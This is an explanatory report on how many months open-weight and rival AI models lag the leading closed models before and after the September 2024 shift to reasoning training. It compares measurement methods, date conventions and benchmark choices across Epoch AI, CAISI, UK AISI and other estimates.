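# How far open and rival AI models trail the leader: catch-up lags before and after the shift to reasoning training

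## Open and closed models, and what changed in September 2024

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting one small piece at a time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Only a few companies have held the lead. OpenAI led with GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, and Google and Anthropic have each led since. Each time, other developers reached the same level some months later, and some of them released their models for anyone to download.

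The frontier is the best capability that any publicly released model has reached by a given date. The catch-up lag is the time a follower takes to match the frontier as it was on that date. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model trained in a new way. Researchers disagree about whether followers have caught up faster since then, and by how much.

### What it means to have the weights

A model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are called weights, or parameters, and training adjusts them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. If a model is closed, its developer keeps the weights private, and customers use it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers.

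"Open source" is a stricter standard. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which has historically set the standard for the term, published a definition that requires developers to share the training data and code along with the model. Meta's Llama models do not meet it, as TIME pointed out the following month, because Meta releases only the weights. Meta also requires users to accept a policy against military and other harmful uses. Such terms are hard to enforce once someone has the file, and they don't affect the catch-up lag because the capability is available with or without them.

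An open model stays available after its release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the benefits and risks of this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). People can run the model privately and adapt it, and no provider can change it or take it away from them. For the same reason, nobody can recall it, monitor how people use it, or stop them from removing its safeguards.

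### Two stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers run an enormous body of text through the network, for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it mostly continues whatever text it is given. Everything after that is post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer is scored, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

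Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores a model's answers using people's preferences between them. This suits tone and helpfulness, but it suits long calculations much less well, because someone would have to check each step for mistakes. The alternative is to train on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. Bengio and colleagues use the standard name for this, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This report calls it "reasoning training".

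The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a detailed description of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A rule gives each attempt a reward *r*, mainly for a correct final answer (there is also a reward for laying the answer out in the required format). The program then works out how far each attempt stands above or below its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

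Suppose that four of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the other twelve score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. Training makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less so. (A question that the model always gets right, or never does, teaches it nothing about correctness, because every attempt equals the mean.)

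No one grades the steps in between. Even so, in DeepSeek's first experiment the responses grew longer during training and included more checking and more changes of approach. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before its final answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answers that it is a sugar cube, then explains away the fact that sugar is white. The reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the lines of the riddle. At one point it rates the pencil and the candle as good fits, but it correctly settles on the coffee bean.

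Each word of a reasoning trace takes computation during inference, the stage when a model produces its answer. A reasoning model's performance therefore depends partly on how much computation it is given for each answer, which complicates scoring it with a single number.

### What OpenAI released on 12 September 2024

The model was o1-preview, an early version of o1, which OpenAI was still developing. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. Performance kept rising with more of this training, and it also rose with more computation at the time of answering. o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems with one attempt each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to choose from 1,000. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach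 "differ substantially" from those of pretraining.

These are OpenAI's own figures for GPT-4o, its existing flagship, and the two new models, with one attempt per problem in the first three rows:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths (%) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science (%) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| MMLU, multiple choice across many subjects (%) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |
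| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

o1's gain over GPT-4o was very large on problems that take many steps but small on MMLU, where GPT-4o already did well and left little room to improve. OpenAI (2024) acknowledged in its product announcement that GPT-4o would remain more capable for many common uses in the near term, but it still reset its model numbering to 1.

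OpenAI also decided to show users a summary of each trace instead of the trace itself, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A rival that can collect the traces can use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

### Why this date makes a usable boundary, and where it blurs

According to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report 2024* (2024), the leading laboratories' results converged through the year, and OpenAI's competitors seemed for a while to have closed the gap, until o1's early results reopened it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, starts its "reasoning" era on the day o1 was released. Until then, followers had mainly needed a bigger and better pretraining run. After o1, they also had to reproduce a training method whose details OpenAI had not published.

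The pretraining era comes before 12 September 2024 and the reasoning era after it, but this boundary is approximate in several ways.

OpenAI changed the scale and target of reinforcement learning, but step-by-step reasoning and post-training both predated its o1 models. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison described the models as a specialised extension of the trick of telling a model to think step by step, which people had used since a May 2022 paper. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions that reinforcement learning was already a usual stage in building language models, and that training on worked multi-step solutions had already brought gains.

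Pretraining also continued. OpenAI said that day that it would keep releasing GPT-series models, and Bengio and colleagues find that more computation in initial training still improves models, even though post-training accounts for a growing part of the gains. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without reasoning training, scores 137.6, against 129.4 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is only loose evidence that better pretraining helped, because some of the eight-point gain may come from improvements in ordinary post-training.

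On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the earlier period, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, three months into the reasoning era. They also add a third era, which starts with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and centres on agentic tasks, such as changing a codebase, which a model completes over many steps with tools. A two-way split puts the models from this third era in the reasoning era. That seems fair, because they are still reasoning models, but it makes the second era less uniform.

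### The lag, and who is lagging behind whom

The simplest way to calculate a lag is to take an open model's release date and subtract the earliest date on which any closed model had scored as high. yaroslavvb (2026) uses this method in *How far behind is open-source AI?* GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026 and scored 51 on a composite index kept by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It lagged 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first closed model to score that high.

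By then, however, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had scored 60. This nine-point difference on the same day is the point gap. The 3.4-month lag does not directly show how long an open model will need to make up the nine points, which nobody can know until one has done so.

The lag also depends on which follower is compared with which leader. People use three comparisons, often interchangeably: open models with closed models, Chinese models with US models, and the second-placed closed laboratory with the first.

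The first two overlap heavily at present, because the strongest open models of 2025 and 2026 have mostly been Chinese, but they are not the same. In Epoch AI's table, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is Chinese and closed, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 are American and open. The overlap was weaker in 2023 and 2024, when the open model that matched GPT-4 came from Meta, so that lag was between two American companies. (Epoch AI lists a more recent Meta model, Muse Spark of April 2026, as available only through an API.) Comparing the eras is difficult because the leading open developer changed at about the same time as the training method. If the lag shortened, part of the reason may be that DeepSeek caught up faster than Meta did.

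In February 2026 the best models from the closed rivals Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were tied within the margins of error, with ECI scores of 156.6, 155.9 and 155.3. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released in late January, scored 148.2. Closed rivals can also swap places. A chart that readers discuss in *How far do open weights trail the frontier* shows how many months each leading OpenAI model was ahead of Anthropic, and allows for negative values where OpenAI was behind.

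### The puzzle, and why the answer matters

Three commonly cited figures for the lag are hard to reconcile. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, and Epoch AI's general estimate in late 2024, as reported by TIME, was about a year. DeepSeek-R1, which many people count as the match for o1-preview, appeared about four months after it. Many published estimates for 2026 are between about three and seven months. Epoch AI's average for January to May is four months, or six under a stricter rule, and AISI's range for cyber skills is four to seven. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose makers keep the questions unpublished so that developers cannot train on them, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Depending on the figures used, followers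 now catch up about four times as fast as they did with GPT-4, or less than twice as fast as Epoch AI's general estimate for late 2024.

Investors care about a lead because, while it lasts, a laboratory can sell something that nobody else offers. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that open models will stay close behind at a fraction of the cost, turning models into a commodity and ruining the laboratories' margins. Prices do differ. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far.

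The lag gives people who defend computer systems time to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar abilities in open models, which no company can switch off. That time can be short. In a 2026 report that appears on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Ament, Edelman and colleagues used the open model GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users.

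Governments also care about this lag. Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos told TIME that if the gap is wide, dangerous capabilities will show up first in closed models, which are easier to regulate. If it is narrow, regulators have to think much earlier about open models, for which "there's no central, regulatable entity". A government might be able to study a new capability in closed models and legislate before anyone could download an open model that has it if the lag is 16 months, but probably not if it is four.

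## How a lag in months is calculated

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, 16 months after the first version of GPT-4, and it was better than that version. It scores 128.05 on the ECI in the table that Epoch AI published in October 2025, close to the 128.42 of GPT-4o, which had come out only ten weeks before it. So Llama 3.1 405B was 16 months behind at the first GPT-4's level of capability and 2.3 months behind at GPT-4o's, and both figures are correct.

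### Crossing thresholds on one benchmark

The simplest method needs only one benchmark. It sets score thresholds, say every five percentage points, and records when the first closed model and the first open model reached each one. The lag at a threshold is the time between those two dates. For example, DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview, so the lag is 4.3 months at any threshold where o1-preview was the first closed model to reach it and R1 the first open one.

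An invented example shows how much still depends on the counting. Suppose closed models score 42% in January, 58% in May and 71% in September, while open models score 47% in June and 60% in December:

| Threshold | First closed model | First open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | January | June | 5 months |
| 45% | May | June | 1 month |
| 50% and 55% | May | December | 7 months |
| 60% | September | December | 3 months |
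| 65% and 70% | September | none yet | unknown |

The average lag across the five completed crossings is 4.6 months. However, the 50% and 55% thresholds involve the same two models, which are counted twice only because the May model made a big jump. Counting that pair once lowers the average to 4.0 months.

The method that yaroslavvb applied to GLM-5.2 gives a much lower figure for the same scores, because it measures only one lag per open model, at that model's own score. The June model's lag is one month and the December model's is three, so the average is two months. This method always gives a figure at the low end, because the highest threshold an open model crosses is the one closed models crossed most recently, and so has the shortest lag. The average leaves out the seven months in which no open model could reach 50%.

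Testers rarely run every model. The lag comes out too short if they skipped the first closed model to reach the threshold, and too long if they skipped the first open one. Scores also vary by chance, and the first model to cross a threshold is often one that scored a little high by luck. The side with more models in the test has more chances of a lucky score. That is usually the closed side, so luck tends to lengthen the lag.

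A single benchmark also covers a narrow range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 was much better. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Tracking the lag from 2020 to 2026 therefore requires combining many benchmarks.

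### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) comes from the testing of people. Examiners have a table of which students got which questions right, and they want to know how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used this approach when it evaluated the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Its version is the simplest one, the one-parameter logistic model:

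p = σ(θ − δ)

- p is the probability that a given model solves a given task.
- θ (theta) is the model's capability.
- δ (delta) is the task's difficulty.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

When capability equals difficulty, p is 50%. A model one unit above the task's difficulty solves it 73% of the time, and a model one unit below solves it 27% of the time. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a program searches for the values that best fit all the successes and failures in the table. Only the differences between these values are meaningful, because adding 100 to every θ and every δ would not change any prediction.

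Two models therefore don't need to have taken exactly the same tests to be compared. If a model has attempted only some of the tasks, the program can still estimate its θ from those, since results from other models help to determine how hard the tasks are. For one of its cybersecurity benchmarks, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on a subset of the tasks and used IRT to estimate the overall score.

The scale is easier to read in odds than in probabilities. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9. In the one-parameter model, the odds equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities. This ratio is therefore the same on every task.

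CAISI stretches the units so that every 200 points means three times the odds of solving a task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its scale as 400 points for ten times the odds, which makes 200 points worth about 3.2 times, so the "three" is evidently a rounded figure. In the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each give or take 28. The difference is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14. (The rounded rule gives 3^(460/200), or about 12.5.) For tasks of three different difficulties, a factor of 14 works out like this:

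| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance | Its odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |

The same 460-point gap equals 51 percentage points on the hard task and 9 on the easy one, so a gap in raw benchmark scores means little unless we know how hard the benchmark was for both models.

Average scores across a whole benchmark are also closer than a factor of 14 would suggest. On PortBench, an unpublished software test that CAISI built, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about 4.5 times as high. Part of the reason is probably that a benchmark includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can, and a difference in ability hardly changes the scores on these. The one-parameter model also assumes that one AI model has the same advantage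 over another on every kind of task, which may not be true.

The ECI rests on a slightly different formula, which Ho and colleagues developed at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the difficulty of a whole benchmark. The slope α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a model that can do one can do most of them. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. To fix the scale, they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The ECI uses more readable units. In Epoch AI's tables, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, which suggests that these two models now anchor the scale.

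They used averages for whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable. As a result, a benchmark split into two similar halves would count double, even though the answers hadn't changed. CAISI has the results for each task and gives equal weight to each of five domains (such as mathematics and cybersecurity) and to each benchmark within a domain.

A single score also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A model four months behind on a composite score could be level with the leader in one skill and a year behind in another.

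### The distance between two curves

Once every model has one score, the best closed score so far and the best open score so far can be plotted as two lines against time. Each line stays flat until a model in its group sets a new record, then steps up. The vertical distance between the lines on a given day is the point gap, and the horizontal distance at a given score is the catch-up lag.

Epoch AI measured both distances in October 2025, for the period since January 2023. The horizontal distance averaged 3.5 months across all the ECI scores at which both lines exist (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch AI rounds down to three in its headline. The vertical distance averaged 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

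These intervals are wide, and the gap varied a lot over the period being averaged. Epoch AI allowed for noise in the scores and rated Llama 3.1 405B (128.05) on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130), so the gap was zero for a few weeks in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini. The study made the same allowance for earlier models, counting DeepSeek-V2 (125) as having caught up with GPT-4 (126) after about 14 months. Epoch AI also warned that the gap at the end of the period probably looked larger than it was, because some of the newest open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had too few results to get a score.

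The lag can also be measured between straight trend lines instead of staircases. In its July 2026 assessment, CAISI fitted one line to American frontier models and another to Chinese ones, counting a model as frontier if it was more capable than every earlier model from the same country. This compares countries, not open and closed models. The lines start with o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning. The horizontal distance between trend lines depends less on who released a model most recently than the distance between staircases does. But this method assumes that each side improves at a steady rate, and the fit is uncertain, which CAISI shows as a shaded band around each line.

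A quicker way to convert a point gap into months is to divide it by the frontier's rate of improvement. Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the frontier was rising by 0.55 of their units per year, and that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other. Dividing 0.2 by 0.55 gives about 0.36 years, or a little over four months. They conclude only that the laboratories are probably a few months apart. The method doesn't seem to support a more precise estimate, because the result changes whenever the frontier speeds up or slows down.

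The roughest method is to find the closed model that the follower most resembles and look up its release date. The UK's AI Security Institute did this for cyber skills in July 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute found GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 8.5 and 5.0 months before it, so the method gives only a range for its lag.

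### Counting day by day, and what counts as a tie

For its May 2026 study Epoch AI changed the procedure. It went through every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and did the same three things for each:

1. Find the open model with the highest ECI score released by that day.
2. Look back along the record of frontier models for the most recent date on which the best model was not significantly better than this open model.
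3. Count the days from that date.

These daily lags averaged four months. The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

When the lag is counted daily, it grows by one day each day until a new open model appears, then drops. The scores in Epoch AI's table show how large the drop can be, even before any allowance for ties. On 19 April 2026 the best open models scored below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released on 7 August 2025, so the lag was 8.4 months. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which beat GPT-5, and the lag fell to 5.0 months. By 28 May it had risen to 6.3 months. Methods that measure the lag only on the day an open model comes out always measure it just after a drop.

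The phrase "not significantly better" in the second step allows for uncertainty in the ECI scores, which would have differed slightly with a slightly different set of benchmark results. To estimate this uncertainty, Epoch AI used the bootstrap. It drew a new set of results at random from the real set, allowing the same result to appear more than once and others not at all, and fitted the ECI again. Repeating this many times gives many versions of every model's score. The open model counts as having caught up with an earlier closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the versions, for example 50 out of 1,000.

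Epoch AI compares the two models' scores within the same resampled version. This pairing is necessary because the scores tend to move together. For example, if a version makes the hard benchmarks look harder, every model that did well on them gets a higher score. The published intervals don't capture this shared movement. Kimi K2.6's interval (148.4 to 159.3) overlaps GPT-5.5's (155.4 to 165.8), but one model could still be ahead in nearly every version.

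The 5% rule favors the follower. An open model that comes out behind a closed one in 90% of the versions is probably worse, but still counts as level with it. Fewer test results can also shorten the calculated lag, because a noisier score is harder to tell apart from the scores above it. Epoch AI reports that under a stricter rule, where the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag is six months instead of four.

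Kimi K2.6 shows where the difference comes from. These are some of the relevant scores in Epoch AI's table:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (closed) | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | 11 December 2025 | 153.72 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (closed) | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 5 February 2026 | 155.28 |
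| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

On the best estimates, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, so closed models had passed its level on 18 November 2025, 5.0 months before it came out. If Gemini 3 Pro and both versions of GPT-5.2 counted as ties, Claude Opus 4.6 would be the first model clearly ahead, and the lag would be 2.4 months, counted from 5 February 2026. A difference of less than three points, which may be noise, can therefore roughly halve the lag. This is an illustration, not Epoch AI's result. The table doesn't include the bootstrap versions needed to determine which of these models were tied.

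The tie rule also helps explain why the lag and the point gap from May look mismatched. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 8.5 months apart. That is about twice the four-month lag. If ties don't count, the lag is six months and the mismatch is much smaller.

The May gap is slightly larger than the October one, as Epoch AI notes, but this is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind. The May gap of four months is well inside October's interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The October study also averaged over levels of capability, while the May study averaged over days. The scores had changed too, with o3 about 6 points below GPT-5 in October's table and less than 3 below in May's. The October table lists separate scores for the same model at different reasoning settings, while the May table lists one score per model.

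### Looking back and looking ahead

DeepSeek-R1 trailed o1-preview by 4.3 months. A chart could plot that lag at September 2024, when o1-preview came out, or at January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 caught up.

If the lag is dated to January 2025, it is backward-looking and measures how long ago the best closed models were at the level the best open models have now reached. Epoch AI presents its October 2026 estimate for cyber skills this way, with the open model GLM-5.3 scoring where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Dating the lag to September 2024 makes it forward-looking, so that it measures how long open models will take to reach the level closed models have now.

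People usually care about the forward-looking question because they want to know how much time they have to prepare. But lags can be measured only for levels that open models have already reached, which biases the answer. Suppose someone in October 2026 collects every closed model released since April and averages the lags of those that open models have matched. No lag in that sample can be longer than six months, because only six months have passed. The average therefore leaves out any model that takes longer to match.

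On a forward-looking chart, the lag would therefore seem to shrink towards the present even if followers were no faster than before. This makes the chart a poor way to tell whether catching up has sped up since 2024, unless it includes the unfinished cases, which still give a minimum lag. For example, on 28 May 2026 no open model in Epoch AI's table had a higher score than Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag at that level would be at least 6.3 months if ties don't count. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a study, and their methods for handling it, known as survival analysis, would work here too.

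A backward-looking lag avoids the bias because every gap it includes has already closed, but it is slow to reflect new advances by the leader. If a closed laboratory makes a large jump tomorrow, thresholds above the old record will add nothing to the average until an open model crosses them, which may take a year. A daily count responds sooner because it keeps rising while followers remain behind, but it doesn't predict how long they will take to catch up.

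### Which date to count from

All these methods need one date for each model, but a model has several. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI's table lists both dates. DeepSeek released the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December 2025, and it scored just below o3. Its lag is 7.5 months counted from o3's release, or 11.4 months counted from the announcement. The longer figure assumes that the model OpenAI announced was as good as the one it later released.

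Updates cause a similar problem. DeepSeek released a better version of R1 on 28 May 2025. Epoch AI's October table lists that as the update's release date, but gives its publication date as 20 January, when the original came out. The May 2026 table gives 28 May for both. Using the January date would credit DeepSeek with the improved scores four months too early.

For open models, the natural date to use is the day the weights become available, which may come after the announcement. According to Clark, the AI Security Institute was still waiting in July 2026 for the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 before testing it on the same basis as other open models.

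The date on which training finished would be better for comparing what the laboratories themselves can do, but they seldom publish it. A laboratory may spend months testing a finished model before selling it, and Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models at all. Followers have delays of their own, so what matters is the difference:

lag in training = lag in release + leader's delay − follower's delay

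If the leader holds a finished model for six months before release and the follower holds its own for one month, a four-month lag between releases means a nine-month lag between the dates training finished. If both wait equally long, the two lags are the same.

The best date depends on the purpose. For defending a computer system, it is the day attackers can first download the weights. The announcement may be a better starting point for studying how fast rivals can copy an advance, because that is when rivals learn the advance is possible.

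## How the choice of benchmarks changes the answer

The open model DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) described it and two other new Chinese models as comparable in intelligence to the leading closed models, at between half and one-sixth of the price. The next day, CAISI put it about eight months behind the American frontier. yaroslavvb used Artificial Analysis' index and got 2.2 months, the shortest lag in that record.

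How far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed in July also depended on the test. The model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), so it showed no lag on that test. But UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found its cyber capabilities "significantly below" those of the newest frontier models.

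### DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on two sets of benchmarks. On the set DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's own set, it was about level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both comparisons matched V4 Pro to the most similar American model, so the six-month difference must come from the tests and how each side ran them.

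CAISI had committed itself to its benchmarks in advance, which rules out picking the ones where DeepSeek did worst. These are some of its scores, in per cent:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025, competition maths | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SMT 2025, competition maths | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024, competition maths | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| FrontierScience, olympiad and PhD-level science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
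| GPQA-Diamond, expert-level science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repair | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench, rewriting a program in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and came within five points on two more. On the other three, it trailed by 14 to 17 points.

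This pattern remains when scores are converted to odds, which allows for the way differences shrink near 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of a correct answer were nearly three times those of Claude Opus 4.6 on OTIS-AIME-2025 (97 to 3 against 92 to 8), but only half as high on ARC-AGI-2. The first ratio is rough because a maths contest has few questions. Still, the two models seem to be good at different things, so their composite scores depend on how much each of those things counts.

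CAISI weights its five domains equally. Among these nine tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only one for cybersecurity, ARC-AGI-2 is the only one for abstract reasoning, and PortBench is one of two for software engineering. The three tests on which DeepSeek did worst therefore carry half the weight, while the three maths contests share a fifth. If all nine tests counted equally, the worst three would carry a third of the weight, and the lag would probably be shorter.

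In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) also trace the large gap in CAISI's overall score to these three tests. They note that CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest, that PortBench is private to CAISI, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards. This scoring difference probably matters less than it seems. According to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?*, the official scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were each about six points higher than CAISI's, so CAISI's scoring lowered the American models' results too.

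Brand and Lambert's broader objection also applies to Epoch AI's index. Both organisations run models in a very simple setup, in which the model issues commands in a loop until it has used up a fixed amount of text. Programmers use models inside richer tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and developers train their models in those tools. Brand and Lambert complain that benchmarks with simple setups make it look impossible for a model to move an application to another programming language, although the software project Bun has already made such a move, with a million lines of changes. This is a good reason to distrust the absolute scores, but what it means for the lag is less clear, since better tools would help closed models too. Brand thinks the true gap is smaller than Lambert does.

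### Seventeen benchmarks, public and private

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 LessWrong post by the maintainers of the private machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, used about 110 threshold crossings on 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

The maintainers dated each lag to the release of the open model that crossed the threshold. One reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind at one threshold when closed models released much more recently had only just outscored it. The maintainers explained that a new open model closes every remaining gap below its score, including gaps at thresholds that closed models reached long before and no earlier open model had matched. Kimi K2.5 was less than ten months behind the frontier, but the gap it closed at that threshold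 had lasted about ten months.

Because no benchmark includes every model, Claude Opus 4.7 judged for each crossing whether the closed and open models on record were plausibly the first to reach the threshold, and wrote a justification. It excluded a crossing if an untested model would probably have changed the lag significantly, or if the same two models already had a crossing on that benchmark. The maintainers reviewed these decisions and overruled some, in every case to accept a data point that Claude had rejected. They published the data, the code and the justifications. That is a lot of discretion for about 110 data points, but it could have produced the difference between public and private benchmarks only if it was applied differently to the two groups.

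On both groups of benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. The groups share no benchmarks, so the maintainers think the matching results suggest, but don't prove, that the trend is real.

yaroslavvb's chart shows the opposite. In that record the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, only a month before the low point in the WeirdML maintainers' chart, and then shrank to between about 2 and 3.5 months. yaroslavvb's method gives low figures, but that alone doesn't explain why the lag shrank, since the method was the same throughout. The use of a single index probably matters as well. An open model that is ahead of a closed one in maths and behind it on abstract puzzles can be level with it on average, whereas the WeirdML maintainers would count the lag on each test separately.

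### Why open models might do worse on private tests

One possible cause is contamination. The questions and answers of a public benchmark spread across the web, and unless a developer filters them out of the pretraining text, the model may partly remember the answers. A developer can also train towards a test without using its questions, by writing similar practice tasks or keeping whichever training changes raise the score. The WeirdML maintainers suspect that open developers do some combination of the two. Clark had a similar impression of Kimi K3, which he found brittle in a way that "smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'", meaning that Moonshot may have tuned it for the benchmarks at some cost to its general ability.

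Both open and closed developers have a strong incentive to score well on benchmarks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) warns that benchmarks become more prone to distortion as they become more important.

Lambert (2026) writes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a program can score, and that followers, often Chinese laboratories, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. Lambert expects the Chinese laboratories to keep up on a benchmark as long as someone can build an environment that mirrors it. Models learn real skills this way, but those skills may not carry over to tasks for which no one has built an environment.

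Closed laboratories may also have broader training data. The WeirdML maintainers note that these laboratories have larger resources and get feedback from business customers who use their models. Lambert adds that the frontier is moving into fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, which have much less public material than programming. A private benchmark captures only some of this advantage, because its tasks still tend to be the kind that a program can check. The maintainers therefore speculate that the lag in real work is even longer than eight to ten months, although they say they don't have much data to support this.

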